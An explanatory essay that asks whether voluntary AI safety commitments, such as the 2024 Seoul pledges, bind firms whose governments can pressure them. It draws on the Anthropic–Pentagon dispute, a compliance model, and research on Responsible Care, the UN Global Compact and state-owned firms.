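# Whether voluntary AI safety commitments bind firms that answer to their governments

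## What are voluntary commitments, and when does a firm answer to its government?

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a firm that no law obliges it to make or keep. Since 2023, most of the leading developers of artificial intelligence have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, publish how they judge the risks, and hold a model back if the risks are too high. Governments have often convened the signings, but no court enforces the promises. Some signatories are state-owned, and the others work under governments that can give them orders, buy from them or shut them out of a market. Any of these governments may one day want something that the promises rule out.

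Firms with very different ties to government can sign the same pledge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each would publish a safety framework, meaning a plan for finding and dealing with severe risks in its models, and would "not develop or deploy" a model whose risks it could not reduce enough. The signatories included Anthropic, the private San Francisco laboratory that makes the Claude models, and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, a public body in Abu Dhabi.

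Anthropic's conflict began in autumn 2025, when the US Department of Defense told it to drop all its limits on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the dispute. Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to comply. Anthropic refused, and the government declared it a supply-chain risk and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Strictly, the dispute was over a related promise, since the two limits came from Anthropic's own usage policy, which is separate from the Seoul commitments.

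For TII the matching case is hypothetical. Suppose Abu Dhabi's government wanted to deploy a model that TII had judged too risky to release. This is plausible, since TradeArabia's *Three Abu Dhabi defence AI startups debut at Eurosatory Paris* (2026) describes three defence firms that grew out of TII's technology. TII could hardly refuse publicly and sue. Under the founding law of its parent council, in the Government of Abu Dhabi's *The Official Gazette* (2020), the emirate's Executive Council approves the parent council's plans and budget and can add or remove functions. The Executive Council's chairman appoints the parent council's board and secretary-general. Any disagreement might be settled privately in a budget meeting, and outsiders would see only that the model had launched.

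### Three meanings of "bind"

Lawyers usually call a promise binding if a court would enforce it. By that test, a purely voluntary commitment never binds, though some commitments can still have legal consequences. In some countries, a regulator can treat a false public promise as deceptive advertising. Anthropic's two limits were contract terms that restricted the Pentagon as a customer, but they did not oblige Anthropic to keep insisting on them.

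The prospect of losing customers, staff, investors or its place in an initiative can also hold a firm to its promise without any court. But the firm may decide to accept those losses. The threat of bad press will do little to stop it from breaking a pledge if keeping the pledge means losing its largest customer or its chief executive.

In the rest of this discussion, a commitment binds a firm if it changes what the firm does when keeping it is against the firm's interests, whether or not a court could enforce it. The definition includes this condition because a firm that promises what it would have done anyway can keep its promise for years without the promise having any effect.

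This standard is hard to apply even to a well-documented case. Anthropic says that the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Something plainly held the company to its position, but it is less clear that the published policy did. Anthropic also argued that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and managers who believed that might have refused even without a written policy. Under the same pressure, the company dropped most of its other restrictions.

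### How a government gets a hold on a firm

A state-owned firm is one that a government controls, even if it holds less than half of the shares. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the issue of human rights* (2016) adopts a definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, under which a state with a minority stake still counts as the owner if the law or the company's articles give it control of the firm or the board. A government does not control a state-linked firm in this way, but the firm has a large government shareholder, has state-appointed leaders or depends heavily on state funds. TII belongs with the state-owned firms because it is part of a government body, which gives the government more direct control than any shareholding would.

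A wholly private firm is by definition free from government influence through share ownership, but any government can use the other channels to some degree.

A government that appoints a firm's leaders seldom needs to give it orders. Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, the crown prince, heads Abu Dhabi's Executive Council, and the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed chairs Advanced Technology Research Council board meeting* (2024) shows him also chairing the board of TII's parent. One person leads both the board that submits the plans and the body that approves them. Private firms can have similar ties. In China, the Communist Party's constitution provides for a party organisation in any enterprise with at least three party members, including privately owned ones.

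A government can use money to influence a firm by funding it or by buying from it. Abu Dhabi funds TII's parent through yearly appropriations, and many governments fund private companies through subsidies, guarantees and export credit. The Pentagon was a customer of Anthropic, with an agreement worth up to $200 million when their dispute began. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract through which it buys AI services. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon reportedly made the same request of other AI companies. The department also extended its buying power beyond its own purchases by barring its other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, as recounted by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

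Licences and export controls let a government refuse a firm permission to sell a product, export it or buy parts for it. A government can also use them to put pressure on another country's firms, as Washington has done with licences for advanced computer chips. Security law gives governments the most power, because it can make a request compulsory. At the February meeting, Hegseth warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a statute for securing national defence supplies, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations of every kind to support state intelligence work.

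State direction is an order or pressure from a government that a firm cannot refuse without serious consequences, whoever owns the firm. Ownership mainly affects how much room the firm has to refuse. Anthropic refused, kept its management, offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and sued. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one. In October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely. So Anthropic was able to refuse, though with serious consequences and on uncertain legal footing. By contrast, the secretary-general of TII's parent owes the post to a resolution of the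 Executive Council's chairman. That dependence can also work in a pledge's favour, because an owner who wants the firm to keep its promise can use the same power to make sure it does.

A firm's ability to refuse a government also depends on which government is asking. Its home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, and a host government is that of any other country where it operates. Abu Dhabi's government is part of TII's home government and a host government to OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT. The National reported in *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) that OpenAI signed a series of agreements there after its chief executive met the same crown prince. If Abu Dhabi asked OpenAI for something that broke a pledge, OpenAI could refuse and leave, though it would lose those contracts. A firm can rarely leave its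 home country, where the government has power over its headquarters, its staff and usually most of its assets.

### Initiatives that supply evidence

AI safety pledges are only a few years old, and few have faced strong government pressure. Some initiatives in other industries have a longer record.

Companies that join the UN Global Compact, which began in 2000, promise to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and to report on their progress. Because joining is easy, the Compact is a good place to look for firms that sign and do little. According to the UN Human Rights Council, 242 of about 8,700 business participants described themselves as state-owned in April 2016.

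The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights also date from 2000. Governments, campaigning organisations and oil, gas and mining companies drew them up to prevent abuses by the guards at wells and mines. Those guards are often the host country's police or soldiers, so a company that keeps its promise has to make demands of that country's government.

Member companies of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), founded in 2008 and drawn mostly from internet and telecommunications, pledge to protect their users' expression and privacy against government demands. GNI is the initiative closest to the problem AI developers now face, because it was created to address conflicts between companies and governments.

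The two AI pledges that matter most here are the Seoul commitments and the AI Safety Commitments that 17 Chinese firms signed in December 2024 under China's AI Industry Alliance (the AIIA commitments).

### State ownership and conflicting laws in the UN Guiding Principles

When a firm's promises conflict with a government's demands, official guidance comes mainly from human-rights policy, in the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). Under the principles, states have a duty to protect people against abuse by companies, and companies have a separate responsibility to respect human rights. That responsibility applies to every company, whoever owns it (Principle 14). The principles create no new obligations in international law.

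Under Principle 4, states should take "additional steps" against abuses by businesses that they own or control, or that receive substantial support from bodies such as export credit agencies. Where appropriate, they should require human rights due diligence, a continuing process in which a company looks for the harm it may do and acts on what it finds. One reason is that states have more means to prevent abuses by these firms, since managers typically report to state agencies and ministries have more scope to inspect the firms. Another is that an abuse may put the state itself in breach of international law.

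According to the United Nations Working Group that examined Principle 4 in 2016, whether a firm's act counts as the state's act depends on whether the firm is completely dependent on the state, uses governmental powers given to it by law, or acts under the state's instructions, direction or control. State ownership alone is not enough. A state-owned company's ordinary business might therefore not meet the test, although a private company's act could if it was carrying out a direct order.

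State-owned firms should behave better than private ones if owners have the best means of securing good conduct. *Part 10 (Part II, Chapter 9 UNGP)* (2024), a commentary on the principles, likewise says that respect for rights should in principle be easier to induce in a state-owned enterprise. This assumes that the state wants its firms to respect rights. The Working Group found that in 2016 only a minority of states had set specific human-rights expectations for the firms they owned, and the social-responsibility guidelines that India and China had issued to their state firms did not mention human rights. Outside pressure on the owner is also weak. When UN experts raised the climate effects of the state-owned oil company Saudi Aramco in 2023, they argued that such firms may carry "increased responsibility", but the OECD's *State‑Owned Enterprises and Sustainability* notes that communications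 of this kind are not legally binding. Principle 4 also offers the firm little help when the harmful order comes from the owner.

Principle 23 comes closer to that situation. Under it, companies should comply with all applicable laws and respect internationally recognised human rights wherever they operate. When the two conflict, they should look for ways to honour the principles behind those rights. Under the official commentary, they should go as far as their situation allows and be able to show that they tried. The principle does not require them to break the law. A company might ask for a government order in writing, interpret it narrowly, contest it in court or tell the public about it.

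A sceptic can fairly reply that this standard is hard to fail, because the firm and the government largely decide what was possible, and if the order is secret, nobody else can check.

Under the commentary to Principle 19, a company that cannot stop a partner's abuses, and cannot gain the influence to do so, should consider ending the relationship after weighing the harm that leaving might cause. Partners can include state bodies, according to the commentary to Principle 13.

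A rights-based approach fits AI safety imperfectly. A limit on mass surveillance protects privacy, a recognised right, but a promise to withhold a model because its risks are too high is harder to tie to a specific right. The AI pledges also have no rule of their own for conflicts with a government's demands. In the UK government's account of the Seoul commitments, home governments advise on where to set the risk thresholds. The account does not cover the case where a home government wants a firm to cross one.

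### Four outcomes

When a pledge becomes costly to keep, four outcomes are possible:

- Compliance: the firm does what it promised despite the cost. A government can be the cause of this, for instance when a state owner makes reluctant managers keep their word.
- Free-riding: the firm enjoys the good name of the initiative without doing what it asks.
- Exit: the firm leaves the initiative, or leaves a country so as not to break the pledge there.
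- Override: a government makes the firm act against its pledge while the firm remains a signatory.

Free-riding and override can look identical from outside. In both, a firm breaks its commitment but remains listed as a signatory. In an override, a government forced the firm to break it. Firms have an interest in blaming the government, and governments often have an interest in staying silent, so telling the two apart requires evidence about orders that may never become public. Cases like Anthropic's, where the court record includes emails and draft contract language, are rare.

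Anthropic kept to its two remaining limits, and it was the Pentagon that left. But Hegseth had told the company that his department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Substitution occurs when a less constrained firm takes over the business that a departing firm gave up. A pledge can then bind the firm that made it while the government gets what it wanted from another firm.

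## What makes a firm keep a voluntary pledge, and how does a government's hold change that?

Most research on why firms keep voluntary pledges concerns environmental programmes. Few of those programmes had members whose government wanted them to break their pledges. The research is therefore most useful as a baseline for how well firms keep pledges when no government objects.

### Voluntary programmes as clubs

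A club good is something many people can enjoy at once but that its supplier can withhold from anyone who does not pay, such as a golf course or a toll road. In *Green Clubs*, the political scientists Potoski and Prakash (2013) treat a voluntary programme's good reputation as a club good. Many members can use the programme's label at once, but firms outside the programme cannot use it. Members earn the label mainly by doing what the programme asks, such as cutting waste, and any fees are usually small.

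A club's label has value because some customers, investors and regulators would reward careful firms but cannot easily see which firms are careful. A firm can rewrite a promise it made alone, whereas a club's rules are usually harder to change. The Seoul commitments fall in between, because the signatories share one label but each writes its own safety framework.

Firms in one industry also share a reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied the US chemical industry and found that an accident at one firm harmed other firms more after a major crisis, and less after the industry set up a self-regulatory body.

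A firm that joins a voluntary programme but ignores its rules still gets the programme's label. If enough firms do this, the label loses its value for honest members too. Potoski and Prakash list outside audits, public disclosure of members' performance, and sanctions as defences. All of them cost money, and a strict programme may attract fewer firms. Nash found in *Government Clubs* that the government-run programmes offering the largest regulatory rewards tended to have the fewest members, and attributed this to how agencies had designed the programmes.

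Other scholars doubt that firms free-ride mainly out of calculation. Some think that firms pick up norms from their peers, so regular meetings and the embarrassment of lagging behind can get them to comply. Others point out that small firms may lack the staff or knowledge to comply, in which case an audit will reveal the failure but not fix it. A more cynical view is that industries set up voluntary programmes to head off regulation, so they need only appear to comply.

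Governments are among the audiences that a club tries to impress. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) promised no special treatment to members of 33/50, its voluntary programme to reduce toxic emissions. Yet in a study that Potoski and Prakash cite, the EPA's inspection rate fell by 6.6% for members and rose by 8% for other firms. Governments can also oppose a club. The Nordic governments resisted the Marine Stewardship Council, a label for sustainable fishing, because they wanted to regulate fisheries themselves.

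### Responsible Care, a club without sanctions

American chemical companies founded the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and the industry's polls showed that most of the public disliked chemical companies without distinguishing between them. The industry's main trade association made the programme a condition of membership.

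Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. A firm could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less paper in its offices. Each firm graded itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and after a decade the association had still not expelled anyone for failing to comply.

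King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the programme to test whether peer pressure is enough. They followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that American plants must report to the EPA. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size and industry. Then they checked whether members improved faster than other firms.

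Members did not improve faster than non-members. In the simplest comparison, they improved slightly more slowly, by 0.045 points a year on a measure whose yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. When King and Lenox adjusted for each firm's fixed characteristics, the estimate stayed negative but became too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They were therefore cautious about claiming that membership made firms worse, but more confident that it had not made them better.

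The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1989, firms outside the programme sped up their yearly reductions by about 11 percentage points, while members sped theirs up by less than 2. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have drawn critics' attention to firms that stayed out.

The firms that joined were larger and better known than their peers, and they polluted more. Heavy polluters may have wanted to shield themselves from scrutiny, or they may have had the most to learn. Members may differ from other firms in ways that affect how fast they can cut pollution, which makes a simple comparison of members with non-members unreliable. In an early working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that King and Lenox's simplest comparison ignored this problem, and that their adjusted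 comparison depended on the few plants that had changed membership status and on poor production data.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addressed this problem by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure in New Jersey leads a company to join the programme, its Louisiana plant also enters, although nothing about that plant caused this. The paper used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase was equal to roughly four years of reductions.

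The same researchers found a much more favourable result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

A likely reason for the difference is that an accident wrecks the firm's own plant and makes the news, while somewhat higher emissions cost the firm little. The programme may have taught firms how to prevent accidents, which they already wanted to do. If so, the fall in accidents is a real benefit but weak evidence that the pledge was binding.

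Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory from 2005, but this outside check on free-riding seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either.

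Audits have a better record under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, which also requires outside audits. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash's study of about 3,700 American facilities, found that joining the standard improved compliance with government regulations. This does not directly contradict the Responsible Care studies, because a plant can obey the law without reducing its emissions any further. A plant also risks a regulator's penalty if it breaks the law, but may risk very little by falling short of its trade association's expectations. King similarly wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, as well as on impartial checks.

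### The Global Compact's cheap and costly promises

The founders of the UN Global Compact deliberately left out strong enforcement, hoping that companies would learn from one another and that good practice would spread. A company joins by sending a letter from its chief executive supporting the Compact's principles. Georg Kell, who then ran the Compact, said in 2010 that it "does not make judgments" and that it kept the entry barrier low so that firms with serious problems could join and improve.

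Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, tested whether members improved. They used yearly ratings from 2000 to 2010 of 2,950 listed American firms, 42 of which had joined the Compact. Analysts had scored each firm's environmental and human-rights "strengths" and "concerns" separately. A firm could earn a strength by starting a recycling programme, even an ineffective one, or by adopting a human-rights policy. Concerns included hazardous waste, heavy emissions and major controversies over labour conditions in the supply chain. Fixing these costs much more than earning a strength.

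Berliner and Prakash compared changes in firms' ratings after joining with changes in other firms' ratings over the same years. Relative to other firms, members' strengths rose by 1.45 standard deviations and their concerns rose by 0.71, meaning that members did more of the cheap things while their record on the costly ones got worse. Comparing members only with firms of similar size and profits shrank the effects to 0.96 and 0.49, but they remained significant.

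The weakest point is that joining the Compact may attract attention. If analysts look harder at members, they will find more to praise and more to criticise, even if the firms have not changed. Berliner and Prakash tried to correct for this with a model that separates firms with a clean record from firms that nobody had examined closely, and the results held. But that model could not adjust for the fixed characteristics of each firm. The sample also included only 42 members, all large American companies, so a state-owned firm in another country may not behave the same way.

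Thrall (2021) is more positive about the Compact. He found that members were significantly more likely to respond transparently when campaigners accused them of human-rights abuses. Replying publicly is easier than ending an abuse, so his finding is compatible with Berliner and Prakash's results. Still, replies give outsiders more information, which could make later breaches harder to hide.

The UN Global Compact removes members, mostly for failing to report. Each company must file a yearly statement from its chief executive, along with a questionnaire or a sustainability report. Under the Compact's *2026 Step by Step CoP Submission Guide*, a company that missed the 31 July 2026 deadline became "non-communicating" the next day, and the Compact will delist it on 1 January 2027 if it has still not filed.

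The UN Global Compact's removals began in January 2008 with 394 companies, according to a statement CSRwire carried that year. It expelled another 657 in 2014 (UN Global Compact, 2015). The 372 removed in the second half of that year were a tenth of the participants due to report in those months. By about September 2024, the UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* listed 16,107 names, all removed for not reporting. The 2026 version lists 20,671, but it covers every reason for removal, including participants' own requests to leave.

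Tens of thousands of small firms and charities have belonged to the UN Global Compact, including a bakery in Myanmar and a packaging company in the United States. A delisted participant can no longer use the Compact's name and logo and may forfeit the money it has paid in, according to the Compact's *Non-business application handbook*. This penalty is mild for a small firm that had already lost interest. A large company with a poor human-rights record can avoid delisting by filing a report on time, since the Compact does not verify what members write.

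### A simple model of keeping a pledge

These findings fit a short calculation. Suppose that a firm has already signed a pledge and must now decide whether to keep it. Four things affect the decision if no government is involved:

- R is the reputation gain from keeping the pledge, meaning the extra goodwill from people who can tell that the firm kept its word.
- c is the cost of compliance, including sales that the firm loses by delaying or withholding a product.
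- p is the chance that someone detects a breach.
- F is the sanction after detection, such as expulsion, a lawsuit or the loss of customers.

If a government wants the firm to break the pledge, the firm also faces a penalty for refusing, G, which might be a cancelled contract, a withheld licence or the dismissal of its chief executive.

Signing may bring the firm some benefit S whatever it does afterwards, because its name is on the list. Keeping the pledge is then worth S + R − c − G to the firm. Breaking it is worth S − pF, since the firm saves the cost of compliance and avoids the government's penalty, but runs the risk of a sanction. S appears on both sides and cancels out. The firm therefore keeps its pledge when

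R + pF ≥ c + G.

Because S cancels out, a pledge can be very good for a firm's image and still have no effect on its conduct. Nobody checks whether the Compact's members follow its principles, so outsiders can seldom reward those that do or punish those that do not. R and pF are therefore both close to zero, and a member has reason to do only what takes almost no effort. For the yearly report, p is close to one. Most members file it because it takes little effort and the Compact always notices when it is missing.

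The numbers in the following table are invented. In each case the cost of compliance is 6 and the chance of detection is 0.5.

| Firm and situation | R + pF | c + G | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private firm, no government objection (R = 4, F = 10) | 4 + 5 = 9 | 6 | Keeps the pledge |
| Same firm, government penalty of 5 for refusing | 9 | 6 + 5 = 11 | Breaks it |
| Protected state firm, no order (R = 2, F = 5) | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 | 6 | Breaks it |
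| Same state firm, owner pays a reward of 5 for compliance | 4.5 + 5 = 9.5 | 6 | Keeps it |

The private firm can withstand a penalty of up to 3. Better monitoring would raise that limit. If the chance of detection rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the left side would reach 11 and the firm could just withstand the penalty of 5. Monitoring has less effect on the protected state firm because it has less to lose. Even if detection were certain, its left side would be only 7, enough to cover the cost of compliance and a penalty of up to 1.

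A government can also get a firm to break its pledge without threatening a penalty. If it classifies the work and the private firm's chance of detection falls to 0.1, the left side drops to 5, which is low enough for the firm to break its pledge. The government could also reduce F by shielding the firm from lawsuits or by giving it an excuse that customers will accept.

Free-riding and override look the same from outside but are easy to tell apart in the model. A firm free-rides if R + pF is less than c, because it would break the pledge even if no government asked. In an override, R + pF is at least c but less than c + G. The state firm in the third row is a free-rider, so a later government order to breach the pledge would not change what it does, though the firm could then blame the government.

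Nobody can estimate these terms reliably. Anthropic may have kept its two limits because giving way would have hurt it even more, through lost staff and customers, or because its managers believed in them. Adjusting R makes the model fit either explanation, so it cannot be used to decide which is right. The model also omits the option of leaving the initiative or the country. It is useful mainly for working out which term a government has changed, and therefore what kind of remedy might help.

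### Three expectations about state control

Some people expect state control to weaken pledges. The main theoretical support comes from János Kornai, a Hungarian economist who studied socialist economies and introduced the idea of the soft budget constraint around 1980. A firm has a hard budget constraint if it must cover its costs from its own earnings or shut down. The constraint is soft if the firm expects someone else, usually the state, to cover its losses through subsidies, tax relief, cheap loans or favourable prices. Kornai argued that firms expecting a rescue respond less to costs and prices.

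He was writing about money, and applying his work to voluntary pledges is an inference. A firm that does not fear bankruptcy has less reason to worry about angry customers or nervous investors, so R and F are both smaller, as they are for the state firm in the table. The argument also applies to some private firms, since a government may rescue a private bank or weapons manufacturer that it considers too important to lose.

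But a soft budget can also cover compliance costs. If the state covered half of the state firm's compliance costs, c would fall to 3 and the firm would keep its pledge, because 4.5 is more than 3. State control therefore weakens a pledge only if the state is more willing to absorb the losses from a bad reputation than the cost of keeping a promise. This seems plausible for AI developers, because the main burden of compliance may be delay, and a subsidy does not help much if the ministry wanted the model this year.

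A state firm's concern for its reputation also depends on its customers. Potoski and Prakash report that firms are more likely to join environmental programmes if they have foreign owners or sell to final consumers, and that overseas buyers can be the main incentive in poorer countries. A state-owned developer that sells widely abroad may therefore have a larger R than a private contractor that sells only to the defence ministry.

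Others expect state control to help enforce pledges, and the UN Working Group took roughly this view in 2016. In the model, the state, as owner, adds a reward for compliance or raises the sanction for a breach. It might tie managers' bonuses to the pledge or dismiss managers who break it.

The American nuclear industry is the best example of state power strengthening a voluntary programme, although the state acted there as a regulator. King and Lenox contrast it with the chemical industry, relying on research by Joseph Rees. Nuclear operators had their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which Rees judged highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had a public regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave its assessment to the commission, which in one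 case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox say it also helped that the industry had few companies and that regulation had already limited competition between them.

The nuclear case only partly supports the enforcement view, because the commission wanted safe plants. A state owner that wants a new model released can use the same powers to punish a manager who delays it. King and Lenox also thought that sanctions should come from "informed outsiders", who know what the firm is doing and have no stake in excusing it. A state owner may be very well informed, but it is hardly an outsider, because it shares in the firm's profits and is embarrassed by the firm's scandals.

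A third view is that ownership matters little, because every firm has to answer to its home government. The legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in 2015 that large Chinese firms, private or state-owned, have similar access to markets and subsidies, similar closeness to the state and similar roles in carrying out its policies, so ownership is a poor guide to state control. Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic suggests that a private American firm can also face a very large G, though the government could not dismiss its managers.

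Cases in which a government pushes hard don't help much in choosing between these views. In the table's example, a penalty of 5 makes the private firm break its pledge, and the state firm would break it too, so that case alone would suggest that ownership makes no difference. The two firms differ when the government applies mild pressure or none. If state control weakens pledges, state-owned firms should break theirs more often, even on subjects their governments don't care about. If state control helps enforce pledges, state-owned firms should do better than private ones where the owner wants the pledge kept, and the results should vary considerably from one owner to another. If ownership matters little, private and state-owned firms from the same country should behave much alike, and most of the differences should be between countries.

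Studies that compare types of owner can test some of this if the firms are under the same government. Comparing a Chinese state firm with a private American one would not separate the effect of the owner from the effect of the country.

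## Do state-owned firms keep human-rights pledges less often than private ones?

No study seems to compare how well state-owned and private signatories of the same human-rights pledge keep it. The nearest research on human rights covers only Chinese state-owned firms. A large international study compares state-owned firms with others, but on the environment. The best study of what firms do after joining the UN Global Compact sorts them by whether they are listed on a stock exchange, which has little to do with state ownership. Together, these studies give some support to the idea that state-owned firms behave well on subjects the state cares about, but the evidence is much thinner on rights that the state restricts.

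### Which rights Chinese state-owned firms report on

Whelan and Muthuri (2017), in *Chinese State-owned Enterprises and Human Rights*, examined the ten Chinese state-owned parent companies with the most foreign investment in 2006, along with 34 of their publicly listed subsidiaries. The state owns the parents outright through the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which then held about 120 of China's largest companies.

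Whelan and Muthuri distinguish three levels of pressure on state-owned firms. Transnational pressure comes from bodies like the UN, international campaigners and initiatives like the Global Compact, all of which ask companies to respect every internationally recognised right. National pressure comes from the home country's government and public. Intra-organisational pressure passes from the owner to the head office and then to the subsidiaries. The Communist Party is behind much of the national pressure on a Chinese state-owned firm and all of the pressure from its owner, because the Party controls both the government and the appointment of senior managers.

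The Party favours some rights over others. China has ratified the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights but not the one on civil and political rights. SASAC's 2008 guidelines on social responsibility stress labour rights and sustainable development but do not mention freedom of association. If the state's wishes outweigh transnational pressure, its firms will probably write a lot about working conditions and very little about political freedom.

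To test this, Whelan and Muthuri read the firms' social-responsibility reports from 2007 to 2010 and their websites, in Chinese and English, looking for 33 rights from the two covenants. A firm scored 1 on a right if it had a policy, 2 if it also had processes such as training, 3 if it also monitored the results, and 4 if it also reported properly on all of this.

| Right | UN covenant | Firms reporting on it (of 44) |
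|---|---|---|
| Fair conditions of work | Economic and social | 44 |
| Education | Economic and social | 41 |
| Health | Economic and social | 40 |
| Freedom of expression | Civil and political | More than 22 |
| Privacy | Civil and political | About 15 |
| Freedom of association | Civil and political | About 15 |
| Freedom of assembly | Civil and political | 10 at most |
| Freedom from torture | Civil and political | 10 at most |
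| Fair trial | Civil and political | None |

Economic, social and cultural rights scored about 1.2 on average, and civil and political rights about 0.6. The 0.6 average leaves out eight civil and political rights that no firm mentioned, including the right to a fair trial and the humane treatment of detainees, so the real gap is wider. Whelan and Muthuri also thought the scores for freedom of expression were probably too generous, given press reports of violations in China.

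Even on labour rights, the firms said nothing that might challenge the Party. About 45% wrote that their workers could join trade unions, but independent unions are illegal in China, and none of the firms discussed the right to strike.

The eight firms that belonged to the Global Compact all scored in the top half. The shipping group COSCO, a member, came first with 53 of a possible 132 points. Only five Compact members and two COSCO subsidiaries earned more than a quarter of the points. Members therefore tended to report more fully, which could be because of the pledge or because of the kind of firm that signs it.

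The study has no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much of this is due to state ownership. A shipping company is rarely in a position to deny anyone a fair trial, so a private Danish one might not mention fair trials either. The gaps on privacy and freedom of association are more informative, because companies routinely handle personal data and deal with organised workers. But without scores for private Chinese firms, or for state-owned firms elsewhere, nobody can tell whether 15 firms out of 44 is unusually few.

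### Reports and conduct

A company's report is poor evidence of what the company does. China Mobile's parent company, for example, reported in 2008 that it had adopted two international standards relating to privacy. According to a story in *The Epoch Times* cited by Whelan and Muthuri, the company's chief executive acknowledged at Davos that year that it helped the Chinese authorities get customers' private information whenever they needed it. The newspaper is hostile to the Communist Party, but both accounts could be accurate, because a phone company can protect its customers' data from thieves and still give it to the police.

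Whelan and Muthuri acknowledge this limit. Their scores for the oil company CNOOC, for instance, do not reflect press reports that it had taken people's land in Burma.

Corporate groups add another difficulty because the company that joins an initiative may not be the one doing the disputed work. PetroChina belonged to the Global Compact, but its parent, China National Petroleum Corporation, did not. Campaigners accused the parent of supporting the government of Sudan. The group could benefit somewhat from the Compact's reputation while keeping its most controversial business outside the initiative.

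The firms' omissions may be more informative than what they included. Adding a sentence in favour of freedom of assembly costs almost nothing, so compliance costs can hardly explain why at least 34 of the 44 firms didn't do it. Either the managers thought the right was irrelevant to their business or they expected trouble for mentioning it. The study cannot separate these explanations, but the second fits the firms' silence on strikes, which certainly concern employers.

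Other research on China also points to the owner's influence. Kao, Fung and Li found that Chinese state-owned firms' social-responsibility work seemed to serve the government's interests more than other groups' interests, and that managers overinvested in it for political reasons or to build their own reputations. A state-owned firm might therefore do more than a private one on issues where officials reward action.

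### State-owned firms and the environment

Hsu, Liang and Matos (2017), in *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement*, tested whether state-owned firms do more for the environment, using data on 4,009 publicly traded firms in 45 countries from 2004 to 2014. They counted a firm as state-owned if a government held more than 25% of the votes at every level of the ownership chain, which includes some firms that a government influences but does not control. By this measure, 6.6% of the sample was state-owned. The share was 24.8% in emerging economies and 4.0% in developed ones.

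The financial-data company Thomson Reuters rated each firm's environmental performance from 0 to 100 relative to its industry. State-owned firms averaged 57.4 and the rest 51.1. When Hsu and colleagues allowed for differences between countries and years, the gap fell to about 4 points. Adjusting for size, profits, debt and institutional shareholders narrowed it slightly more and left it significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard for a sample this large. The advantage came from cutting emissions and using fewer resources, and state-owned firms were not clearly better at developing greener products.

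Such ratings draw partly on what companies publish about themselves, so they share a weakness with Whelan and Muthuri's scores. Hsu and colleagues therefore also looked at carbon dioxide emissions around the Copenhagen Accord, the non-binding climate agreement of December 2009. After the accord, state-owned firms reduced their emissions relative to their assets by more than other firms did, and their environmental ratings rose by about 2 points more. Emissions figures are harder to embellish than policy statements, although only about half of the sample had emissions data and the firms had reported it themselves.

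The 4-point gap looks small beside the differences between countries. Chinese firms averaged only 26, although 65% of those in the sample were state-owned, while firms in Brazil, India and South Africa averaged between 53 and 55. These are raw averages, and the Chinese firms may differ from the others in many ways. Still, a firm's home country predicts its rating better than its ownership does.

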